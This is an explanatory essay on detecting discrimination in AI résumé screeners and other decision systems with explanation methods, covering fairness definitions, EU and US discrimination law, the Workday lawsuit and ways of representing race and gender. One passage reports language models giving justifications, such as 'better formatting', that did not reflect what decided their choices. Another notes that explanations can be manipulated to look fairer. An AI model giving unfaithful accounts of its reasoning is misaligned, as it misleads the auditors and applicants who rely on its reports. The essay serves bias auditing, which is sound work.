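# Detecting bias in AI decisions with explanation methods that represent context-dependent identity

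## Biased decisions and the methods that explain them

Employers, banks, courts and hospitals use AI systems to score people when deciding who gets an interview, a loan, bail or a screening test. Such a system may treat some people worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, religion, age or disability that the law forbids as a ground for unfavourable treatment. Often nobody can tell by inspecting the system, because a neural network computes a score using millions or billions of numerical weights that do not explain the result. Explanation methods, which make up the field of explainable AI (XAI), try to identify what drove a decision, and auditors use them to find out whether race or sex influenced it.

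How well an explanation method detects bias depends on how it represents identity. Identity is context-dependent when its meaning and effects vary with a person's other attributes and with the social setting. For example, an employer can hire Black men and white women while rejecting Black women. A method that treats race and sex as two separate columns in a table may represent this kind of identity badly.

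The running example is a hiring system that reads résumés, scores each applicant and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. Such systems are common. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter and rank candidates, but qualifies it with "allegedly". In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims over its screening tools (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, and the ruling does not decide whether they are right.

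### Three things that "bias" can mean

Someone who calls the résumé screener biased may mean that its outcomes are unequal, because it shortlists a larger share of one group than of another. They may mean that its error rates are unequal, because it turns down a larger share of one group among people who could do the job. Or they may mean reliance, which is when changing the protected attribute, or whatever stands for it, in a specified way would change the decision. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) sorts proposed fairness rules into three corresponding types. They require equal decision rates, equal error rates, or "blinding", which limits the effect of attributes such as race on the decision.

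An invented example shows how they differ. One hundred women and one hundred men apply for a job that anyone with four years' experience can do. Sixty of the women have at least four years, and 40 of those have six or more. Forty of the men have at least four years, and 20 of those have six or more. One screener requires six years' experience from women and four from men. Another requires four years from everyone and has no information about applicants' sex.

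| Invented figures | Different bars for women and men | Same bar for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Women shortlisted | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Men shortlisted | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Capable women rejected | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Capable men rejected | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Decisions that would change with the applicant's sex | 40 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

An employer who checked only the shortlisting rates would approve the screener with different bars for men and women and worry about the other one. But the screener with different bars rejects a third of the capable women, 20 in all, and it would have shortlisted every one of them if they had been men.

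The screener with a single bar counts as unbiased partly because the example assumes that years of experience measure ability and nothing else. If it instead counted years of unbroken employment, it would mark down people who had left work to raise children. Where most of those people are women, the length of an unbroken career carries information about sex. An input that carries information about an attribute and can stand in for it is a proxy, as a postcode can be for race. The definition of reliance therefore includes "whatever stands for it", and an auditor has to specify exactly which change to the input is relevant.

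A system's error rates can differ between groups even when it does not receive the protected attribute. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, does not take race as an input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool looked even-handed by another measure, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that, outside highly unusual cases, no imperfect tool can satisfy both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to look for a proxy for the protected attribute, but unequal base rates can also produce such a gap.

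Real audits of hiring systems show the same difference between averages and individual decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text. They gave each model pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. With GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, the callback rates for the two groups differed by 0.14 percentage points, well within chance. Yet the model gave the two profiles different answers in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white name in 871 and the Black name in 904.

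Gao and colleagues do not conclude from the flips that the model relies on race, and the flips alone would not support that conclusion. A model that favoured white names for some postings and Black names for others would produce this pattern, but so would a model that responds erratically to names in general. Measuring how often the answer flips between two white names would help distinguish these possibilities.

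An audit's result can also depend on which decision it examines. In the same audit, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, favoured women in callbacks by 1.85 percentage points. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had that model play a recruiter and estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Keita and colleagues varied more than names. Their male versions also contained words like "decisive" and their female versions words like "empathetic", and this wording explains part of the salary gap. Still, an employer who tested only callbacks would have concluded that the model favours women and missed its higher salary estimates for the male versions.

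### Families of explanation

Explanation methods are meant to identify what produced the outcomes that counts of decisions show. There are several types, and they work quite differently.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. For the résumé screener, it might show (the figures are invented) that an applicant's experience added twelve points to her score, a missing certificate took off five and her sex took off one. The usual software is SHAP, which computes Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over every possible order of revealing the features. When the input is text, the features are words. Some attribution methods do pick out biased decisions. In the experiments in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) on models that detect hate speech, the methods that worked well included occlusion, which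 removes a word and records how the output changes. Gradient-based methods did considerably worse when they summarised a word's scores by their mean instead of their overall magnitude.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. One example is "With one more year of experience you would have made the shortlist". Another is "you would have made it as a man", which comes close to stating directly that the decision relied on sex. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that generates such contrasting cases under constraints the user sets. Its developers used it to check two models for dependence on age, race and sex, and found that reversing a prediction depended more on those attributes in a plain decision tree than in a simplified stand-in for a more complex model. Auditors often choose the change themselves, in what is called a matched-pair test.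 They submit two inputs that differ only in an identity cue, meaning anything from which a system can infer identity, such as a name, a pronoun or a club, and compare the decisions. Gao and colleagues' name swaps are an example.

A language model can explain why it chose a candidate, either in a justification after the answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. These explanations are the easiest to obtain and read, but they may be untrue. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified résumés and read the brief justifications the models wrote. Some justifications described the candidates as equal and then based the choice on grounds such as "better formatting", even though the formatting was similar. The stated reason was not what decided those cases. A factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but rarely appears in its chain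 of thought is an unverbalized bias, and reading the stated reasons more carefully will not reveal it.

Other methods inspect a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input. An auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict an attribute such as gender from those numbers. Another technique traces a decision backwards through the layers. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) discusses an image-recognition network that receives only pixels and has no input labelled "gender", but for which a necktie can serve as a proxy. The investigators passed relevance scores back through the network to find the neurons most closely tied to the unwanted concept. Such inspection can reveal a representation of identity that no one put in on purpose, but it doesn't establish whether the network uses that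 representation in its decision.

Attribution, counterfactuals and probes are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces a description of the model after it has been trained. A language model's own reasons also describe the model, or purport to, but they come from the model itself. An interpretive explanation gives the meaning of the model's behaviour, using knowledge of the social setting. For example, SHAP might correctly report that a postcode lowered an applicant's score. Someone who knew nothing about the city might put this down to commuting time, but someone who knew that its housing is racially segregated would suspect that the model was marking applicants down for race. SHAP cannot supply that knowledge because the model does not contain it.

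### Four phases, two of them disputed

*Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides the work of reducing bias into four phases, which the postcode example also illustrates. In the detection phase, analysts apply explanation methods and discover that the postcode influences the score. In the interpretation phase, they ask what this influence represents, which could be a quirk of the data, a preference for short commutes, or a stand-in for race. In the evaluation phase, they decide whether it is wrong, morally or otherwise, and in the mitigation phase, they look for ways to reduce the bias and its impact. The phases need not happen in strict order.

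Reliance on a protected attribute is not always harmful, so detecting it and evaluating it are separate tasks. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built statistical models of diabetes risk with and without information on race and ethnicity. The models without this information underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, and nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening test they could expect to benefit from. Here, an explanation method that correctly reported reliance on race would flag the model that served patients better. Using race in hiring is morally and legally different, but attribution scores do not capture that difference.

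Few people dispute that evaluation and mitigation require people other than programmers; the disagreement is over detection and interpretation. On one view, which Huang and colleagues call technical XAI, specialists in explanation methods can handle both satisfactorily without much consultation. This view treats an explanation method as something like a general-purpose measuring instrument: it shows whatever is in the model, its readings need little interpretation, and ethicists or policymakers can take them as given. Huang and colleagues oppose this view, and they inferred it largely from an omission in the literature, where surveys discuss what various groups need from an explanation but not what those groups could contribute to producing one.

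Huang and colleagues' own view, integrated XAI, is that both phases require interpretive resources, meaning the concepts, background knowledge and experience needed to recognise a pattern as a particular kind of bias. They locate many of these resources among the people whom the bias harms. The postcode example makes this easy to accept for interpretation. It is harder to accept for detection, because a specialist told to consider race and sex could in principle search for every effect of either. Huang and colleagues reply that many biases are little known outside the groups that suffer them. They add that every explanation method simplifies the model it explains and accurately represents only the biases that suit its simplifications.

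They support the second point with an experiment. They trained a small hiring model on invented data for 120 applicants, with a strong bias against Black women built in. The model rejected all ten Black women, although their average qualifications matched those of the other groups. SHAP values averaged over all the applicants made race and gender look negligible, but the values were much higher when averaged over the Black women alone. A comparison model trained on data with no race or gender bias also yielded small values for both attributes, which an auditor looking for any trace of discrimination could have mistaken for evidence of it. The same software thus missed a bias, revealed it and gave grounds for a false alarm, depending on the model and on how the analysts grouped the applicants. Anyone who audits a résumé screener this way needs to know in advance when to expect each of these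 results.

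## Deciding what would count as discrimination

An auditor who wants to know whether a résumé screener "discriminates against women" has to decide what that means before choosing a method. It could mean that the screener would have shortlisted a particular rejected woman had she been a man, which the auditor can test by changing the sex on her résumé and running it again. It could also mean that the screener applies one rule to everybody and the rule excludes more women than men. Rerunning one résumé may not reveal such a rule. The auditor can test for it by counting the women and men on the shortlist, although the counts don't show why the screener rejected a particular woman. An auditor who runs SHAP without choosing between these claims may get numbers that are relevant to neither.

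The law contains worked-out versions of both claims, and those are the versions that a rejected applicant can take to court.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Three equality directives govern recruitment in the European Union. One covers racial and ethnic origin, one covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and one covers sex. All three distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably, on the ground of a protected attribute, than it treats, has treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. Because the definition includes "would treat", a woman can compare herself with a hypothetical man when no real one had her qualifications. An employer discriminates indirectly by applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless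 the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Someone who alleges direct discrimination needs evidence about the ground for a decision, while someone who alleges indirect discrimination needs evidence about a rule's effects, usually selection rates for two groups. In an indirect case, the employer can then try to justify the rule. Employers have few defences to direct discrimination by race or sex, so it can matter a great deal which kind a case involves, and this isn't always obvious. In the Dekker case (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women on that ground. The same reasoning may apply to a screener that marks down applicants for attending a women's college, even if it has no input for sex.

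American law draws a similar line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. In a disparate treatment case, courts commonly ask whether the employer would have made the same decision "but for" the protected attribute. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court described this test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. A decision can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by pointing to an applicant's missing certificate if she would have got through without it had she been a man. Claimants must meet this test to prove disparate treatment under the federal age discrimination statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main statute on race and sex, also lets them win some remedies by showing that the attribute was one motivating factor.

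According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a claimant alleging disparate impact must show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the specific practice or selection criterion, and show that it caused the impact. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity.

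The name-swapping audit by Gao and colleagues is an example of evidence for a but-for claim. The oldest model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave different answers to the two profiles in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Erratic responses to names would not lean so heavily one way, so this is good evidence that the model treats Black applicants less favourably. It is weaker evidence about any one of the 953 pairs, because some of those differences could still be erratic.

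### Association, intervention and the individual case

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges questions about cause on a "ladder", and explanation methods can be sorted by the rung they reach. For a protected attribute, the first rung asks whether the attribute is associated with the outcome. The second asks whether intervening to change the attribute would change the outcome. The third asks whether, given everything known about this person and this decision, the decision would have been different if the attribute had been different.

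Ordinary Shapley values address questions about association. Marginal versions treat the inputs as independent, so they mainly describe how the model works. Conditional versions account for correlations between inputs, so they are more informative about the population the data came from. Causal Shapley values address questions about intervention, and the analyst must supply a diagram of which variables influence which. Answering the question about an individual also requires equations for how strongly each variable acts on the others. Practical tools usually avoid needing these equations by searching for the most similar profile that gets the opposite decision.

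An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. A screener requires five years of unbroken employment and receives no information about sex. Out of 100 women and 100 men it shortlists 30 women and 50 men, so sex is associated with the outcome. Writing "male" on every woman's résumé changes no decision. But an analyst whose diagram has an arrow from sex to career breaks would let employment histories change along with sex, and would then find an effect. Now take one rejected applicant, who has worked for eight years but took parental leave halfway through. Whether the screener would have shortlisted her as a man depends on whether she would have taken the leave as a man, and no test of the software can settle that. (Some philosophers doubt that race or sex can be a cause of this sort at all, which is a matter for the choice of representation.)

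A claimant who alleges indirect discrimination can avoid the puzzle because she needs to vary only the rule, not her sex. If counting total years instead of unbroken years would put 50 women and 52 men on the shortlist, the gap would fall from 20 percentage points to 2. This would show that the unbroken-years criterion produced most of the disparity. The ladder's questions about intervening on the attribute fit direct discrimination and the but-for test. For indirect discrimination, an auditor needs the association between attribute and outcome, and an intervention on the employer's criterion.

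### Explanations as evidence

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether post-hoc explanations of a deployed model can satisfy the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They concluded that the methods are useful in many cases but cannot guarantee the insights they generate, so they should not be the only safeguard of fair outcomes. At least three limitations support this conclusion. The methods describe how a model reached its scores and do not compare outcomes between groups. Those that sample random variations of an input may give different results on a second run. None of the methods can prove that discrimination is absent.

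The objection about outcomes matters little for a claim of direct discrimination, because the dispute is about the ground of the decision. If a stable and accurate explanation shows that the word "women's" lowered an applicant's score, she doesn't need selection rates to have a case. Unstable explanations are a more serious concern here, because her claim may rest on the explanation of a single decision.

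For indirect discrimination the objection about outcomes is correct as far as it goes. No attribution for one applicant shows that a rule disadvantages women. Yet attributions can help once somebody has the outcomes by group. The SHAP values for an applicant add up to the difference between her score and a baseline, so her score is

f(x) = b + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φₙ(x),

where b is the baseline and each φ is the share of one input. Averaging over the women, averaging over the men and subtracting makes the baseline disappear. What remains splits the gap in average scores into one part for each input. If men average 67 points and women 61, the split might be (again with invented figures) five points for unbroken employment and one for certificates. That points to the criterion the claimant has to identify. It says nothing about whether the employer can justify it, and an average gap in scores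 is not the same as a gap in shortlisting. The calculation also requires somebody to know each applicant's sex, which the explanation software can't supply.

Under either definition, it is difficult to prove that a model does not discriminate. In the hiring model that Huang and colleagues built, averaged SHAP values hid the bias against Black women. Developers can also tamper with explanations. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites research showing that explanations can be made to look fairer than they should, and other work in which explanations matched the model more closely for some groups than for others.

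This weakness matters more for an employer's case than for a claimant's. A claimant in the EU only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. Fahimi and colleagues suggest that an explanation could help to establish the presumption. An explanation that could be wrong may be enough for that when other evidence supports it. An employer who responds with a chart in which sex has a small bar is using the method to show that there was no discrimination, which is the task it does worst.

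### Repairing the system or the society

If the auditor finds that a decision depends on sex or on a proxy for it, what should happen next depends on where that dependence came from. Fahimi and colleagues adopt a scheme by the mathematician Paola Lopez that separates three sources of bias. Technical bias is a mismatch between what a system should measure and what it does measure, with no root in social inequality. Socio-technical bias is a mismatch of this kind caused by social inequality. Societal bias occurs when the data accurately record a society that treats some groups unjustly, so there is no mismatch.

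Lopez's example is an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service to predict whether job seekers would find work. It sorted them into groups with high (at least 66%), medium and low (under 25%) chances, and only the medium group received support. Being a woman, having care responsibilities and holding a non-European citizenship each lowered a person's score. Predicting the labour market after the Covid pandemic from data collected before it would be technical bias. Recording gender only as male or female, when Austrian law also recognises non-binary identities, is socio-technical bias. The lower scores of women, older people and non-EU citizens are societal bias, to the extent that those groups do have worse chances of finding work.

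Because of the thresholds, the same negative attribution can accompany a harm or a benefit, which makes this system's explanations hard to interpret. A job seeker would lose support if a penalty for being a woman took her from 27% to 23%, but would gain it if the penalty took her from 68% to 64%.

Fahimi and colleagues turn the scheme into a sequence of questions for an auditor. Does the explanation show that the decision rests on an identity category or a proxy for one? If so, does that use deviate from reality? If it does, did a structural inequality cause the deviation? They apply the questions to two fictional rejection letters, each listing the three most influential inputs according to SHAP.

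The hiring letter lists three facts about the applicant: she has less than three years' experience in the technology sector, she went to an all-female college, and she cannot program in Java. The college is plainly a proxy for gender. Fahimi and colleagues suppose that the system learned from mostly male applicants' résumés and came to associate being male with being suitable. They judge the deviation against anti-discrimination law, under which gender should not affect access to jobs, and identify it as socio-technical bias. The company can repair the system, for example by adding synthetic résumés to balance the training data, and the applicant can use the letter in a legal challenge. The case is based on a recruiting tool that Amazon withdrew after it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

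Balancing the data may not be enough to remove the bias. If recruiters turned down capable women and the system learns from those decisions, it would learn to do the same even from a training set with equal numbers of women and men.

The credit letter lists the age of the customer's oldest current account (ten years), her four credit cards and her lack of a property loan, but not her gender. The missing loan looks like a proxy for gender only to a reader who knows that past discrimination left women owning less property. Fahimi and colleagues regard a property loan as a legitimate and lawful indicator of financial reliability, so they find no deviation from reality and diagnose societal bias. Repairing the software would not address the cause, so they propose changing who owns property, using the explanation as evidence that the change is needed.

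Fahimi and colleagues admit that the two diagnoses are hard to distinguish. The hiring system's bias could also be called societal, on the grounds that the system faithfully mirrors a technology sector in which most workers are men. Whether the data "deviate" depends on whether they are compared with the labour market as it is or as the law requires it to be, and measurement cannot settle which standard to use. A societal diagnosis also does not excuse the organisation that uses the system, because the organisation could stop using it.

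A decision based on accurate statistics can still be unlawful. In the Test-Achats case (2011), the European Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use accurate statistics to set different premiums for men and women. By that reasoning, a correct finding that women have worse chances of work would not by itself entitle an employment service to count being a woman against them. In the credit case, the criterion is neutral but disadvantages women, so under the law on indirect discrimination the bank would have to show that it is appropriate and necessary as well as predictive. An auditor who concludes that a disparity reflects "societal bias" should still ask whether the decision is lawful.

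The explanation method also limits what an auditor can diagnose. SHAP can show that gender influenced a score but not how the system encodes gender. Fahimi and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for examining the encoding. If every alternative applicant the tool generates for a woman is either a woman or a man, the auditor can see that the system has only two values for gender.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

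All this assumes that somebody has an explanation to examine, and rejected applicants seldom do. The legal scholar Grozdanovski (2025) imagines an admissions system that appears to select applicants by their grades but also factors in where they live, and so rejects people from racially mixed areas. Those applicants could not easily find this out. Courts have also lacked evidence. In its 2020 ruling on police use of facial recognition in Cardiff, the Court of Appeal cited scientific evidence that such software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often, but nobody had shown it concrete evidence of discrimination in that case.

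In the Meister case (2012), the European Court of Justice held that the equality directives do not give a rejected applicant the right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. However, a court may count the employer's refusal to disclose any information against it.

Two other EU laws give people a way to obtain an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Someone subject to such a decision can ask for human intervention, contest the result and obtain meaningful information about the logic involved. Fahimi and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice applied these rules to fully automated credit assessments in 2025. The Court said that a complex formula would not be enough, but that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would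 have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

The word "solely" is an obstacle in recruitment. When a résumé screener passes its highest scorers to a recruiter, the employer can argue that a human makes the decision. An applicant has a good counterargument if no recruiter opened her résumé, but she first has to find that out.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not contain this restriction. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, even if a person has the final say. The applicant can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Grozdanovski argues that Article 86 may be more accessible than Article 22, both in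 its conditions and in the information it offers, but stresses that neither makes disclosure automatic.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, the category on which Article 86 depends. An applicant should check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

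Even a detailed explanation under either article would cover only the applicant's own case. If it resembled the fictional letter that mentions an all-female college, it could support a claim of direct discrimination. It would not include the selection rates for women and men, which she would need to show indirect discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit against Workday shows how hard it can be to get evidence about groups, even with a court's help. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every application failed. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed his age claim to go forward provisionally as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. She reasoned that whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on older applicants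 is a question with one answer for all of them, however much their qualifications vary. At that stage Mobley had to make substantial allegations but did not have to prove them.

The plaintiffs need data to prove their case, and they have been unable to get much of it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected that data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Some of Workday's customers were telling the plaintiffs to get applicant data from Workday, but the judge also declined to order Workday to produce it, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it.

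Judge Lin's June 2026 ruling let several claims continue, including one about proxies. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that one plaintiff alleges hiring tools can identify people with health conditions from signs such as medical leave or a pattern of absences that suggests treatment. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against her as an Asian American because the court had not given permission to add it. In July, Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

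On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs have no expert evidence of an age disparity or its cause, which are two of the three things they must show for the age claim.

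Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end in rejection or silence, so disappointed applicants would give similar accounts whether or not the software disadvantaged older people. Rejection rates by age, with the features on and off, would be far more informative. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

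## Choosing how to represent race, gender and other identities

Suppose the screener rejects an applicant, and she says it would have shortlisted her if she had been white. To test this, an auditor needs a white version of her résumé and must decide what to change. She has a distinctively Black name and a degree from a historically Black university, an American institution founded to educate Black students when most others excluded them. A white applicant would probably have a different name, and might well have gone to a different university, lived in a different postcode and held different jobs. The résumé may still reveal that she is Black if the auditor changes only the name, but changing all of these details would make it describe somebody else.

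How much to change depends on what race is taken to be, and researchers have represented it in four main ways.

| Race as | What the auditor changes | What the auditor holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A column in a table | The entry, from "Black" to "white" | Every other column |
| A signal that the decider perceives | A cue that reveals race, such as the name | Qualifications, and anything else that is not serving as a signal |
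| A set of components | One component, such as the name or the university | The other components |
| A position in society | Many attributes together | Only what the auditor can argue should be equal between the people compared |

### A column in a table

Explanation software usually treats race as a column in a dataset because it works with columns. But people assign the labels in that column, and *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) points out that research on fair algorithms pays little attention to how they do so or why the law protects these categories.

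*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a court case in which the method of labelling ethnicity affected whether evidence was accepted. The US Department of Justice accused a North Carolina sheriff of discriminating against Latino drivers. An expert hired two observers to sit in parked cars, count traffic violations and note which drivers looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded the study, partly because the observers had followed no stated standard for who counted as Hispanic, and ruled that the department had not proved its case. But a police officer who picks out drivers for looking Hispanic is also judging by appearance, without an official record of their ethnicity. For that accusation, the observers' impressions may have been more relevant than census entries.

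### What the decider perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the actual traits. An experimenter cannot randomly assign a race to a person, but can randomly assign names that suggest a race to the résumés an employer reads. Perception also happens at a particular time. An applicant's race may have influenced her schooling and career, so a researcher who treats race as present from birth can hold almost nothing fixed. A researcher who studies the employer's perception can hold the applicant's schooling fixed, because she completed it before the employer perceived her race.

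A cue such as a name is useful only if it changes the identity that the decider perceives. Rose (2022) therefore argues that researchers should measure the racial "first stage", meaning the difference in perceived identity between the people they compare, instead of relying on recorded race. Suppose that changing a name raises the perceived chance that an applicant is Black from 30% to 80%, and that her score falls by 2 points. If the effect is proportional to the change in perception, raising that chance from 0% to 100% would lower her score by 2 ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 4 points. With an AI screener, it is hard to know whose perception to measure. The auditor can survey people about the names, but the model may have learned different associations.

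In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) prefers to keep race in the model rather than replace it with perception, because an employer's perception cannot explain an applicant's qualifications, although earlier discrimination might. He treats the applicant's name as a signal of race, so that race (C) influences the signal (S), which influences the outcome (Y). The experimenter changes S from the value it would have for a Black applicant to the value it would have for a white one, without changing the applicant's race. He compares this to testing whether authenticity affects a painting's price. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Although authenticity has its value by social convention, it is still different from the label.

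Signals are harder to control when the decider sees more of a person. Weinberger's example is a play that restaged the first US presidential debate of 2016, with a man speaking Hillary Clinton's words and copying her gestures and a woman doing the same for Donald Trump. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Audiences read a smile differently on a man and on a woman, so copying Clinton's smile exactly changed its meaning, and the reaction does not show that her gender did her no harm. An experimenter who adjusted the smile would also have to consider the voice, the jokes and the posture, with no obvious place to stop. Weinberger concludes that signal tests work best in narrow settings, such as a résumé on which the name is the only clue to race, and that the causal question loses its clear meaning as the list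 of signals grows.

Even a narrow setting may not isolate race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a small stick and moving her lips. They see a witch casting a spell when the woman has a pointed hat and warts, but a woman talking to herself when she makes the same movements without them.

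The same difficulty affects the quantity that many discrimination studies try to estimate:

E[Y(Black, x) − Y(white, x)],

the average difference in outcome when perceived race changes and the other features, x, do not. Studies that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite found that distinctively Black names trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records. If a researcher states everyone's criminal record in order to remove those beliefs, she also removes part of what the name does. She may have a good reason, for instance that people with equal records deserve equal treatment. But that is a moral judgement about whom to compare, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object when researchers present it as a fact about perception.

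### Components that an auditor can change separately

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) divides race into elements, some of which researchers can vary. It describes two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures their response. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element, such as skin tone.

This approach can account for differences between societies. Wasow and Sen's (2025) lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, quote research that found skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial category in Haiti, where most people identify as Afro or Black, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala. An auditor who tested the same component in both countries could miss the one that matters more in one of them.

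The slides also list surnames closely tied to race. About 90% of people called Washington and 75% of those called Jefferson are Black, while 98% of people called Yoder are white. Replacing Washington with Jefferson would change a component of the résumé but keep most of its racial information, whereas replacing Washington with Yoder would reverse that information. Weinberger objects that the bundle does not explain this difference. Experimenters choose names for what they convey about race, which suggests to him that a name is a proxy for race and not a part of it.

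### A position in society

Kohler-Hausmann thinks all such tests risk mistaking the signs of race for race itself. She defends the social constructivist view that racial categories come from slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, not from biology. A name or skin colour marks somebody's place in the resulting social order, but means little outside that order.

Constructivists disagree about which facts determine a person's race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, distinguish "thin" views, on which race depends only on appearance and ancestry, from "thick" views, which include social facts. The philosopher Charles Mills, for example, listed seven criteria: bodily appearance, ancestry, the person's own awareness of that ancestry, public awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. Sally Haslanger gives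 a thick account of gender, on which a woman is someone who is systematically subordinated in some respect and marked out for this treatment by real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction.

On a thick view, many attributes are constitutive of race, meaning they help make it what it is. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) contrasts this relation with causation. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later, but two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom don't cause a water molecule in this way, because they are the molecule when bonded together.

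They argue that if race and sex were only physical traits, it would make no sense to treat discrimination as a special wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is acting unfairly, but only out of a personal quirk. If society had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it, the same rejection would be discrimination. The difference is the wider pattern of treatment, which a causal analyst would set aside as an "indirect effect".

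An auditor who accepts this needs more than a controlled comparison. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, which both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. Applying it requires an account of the practices that make up the category, and a moral theory of fair treatment given those practices. This is difficult to turn into a procedure. In *Challenging "Subgroup Fairness"*, Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024) suggest testing systems with personas, which are fictional people with jobs, families and goals. The people affected would help develop them. An auditor could then compare whole applicants instead of single attributes. The proposal was untested when they made it, and they warn that personas are expensive to develop and can reproduce stereotypes.

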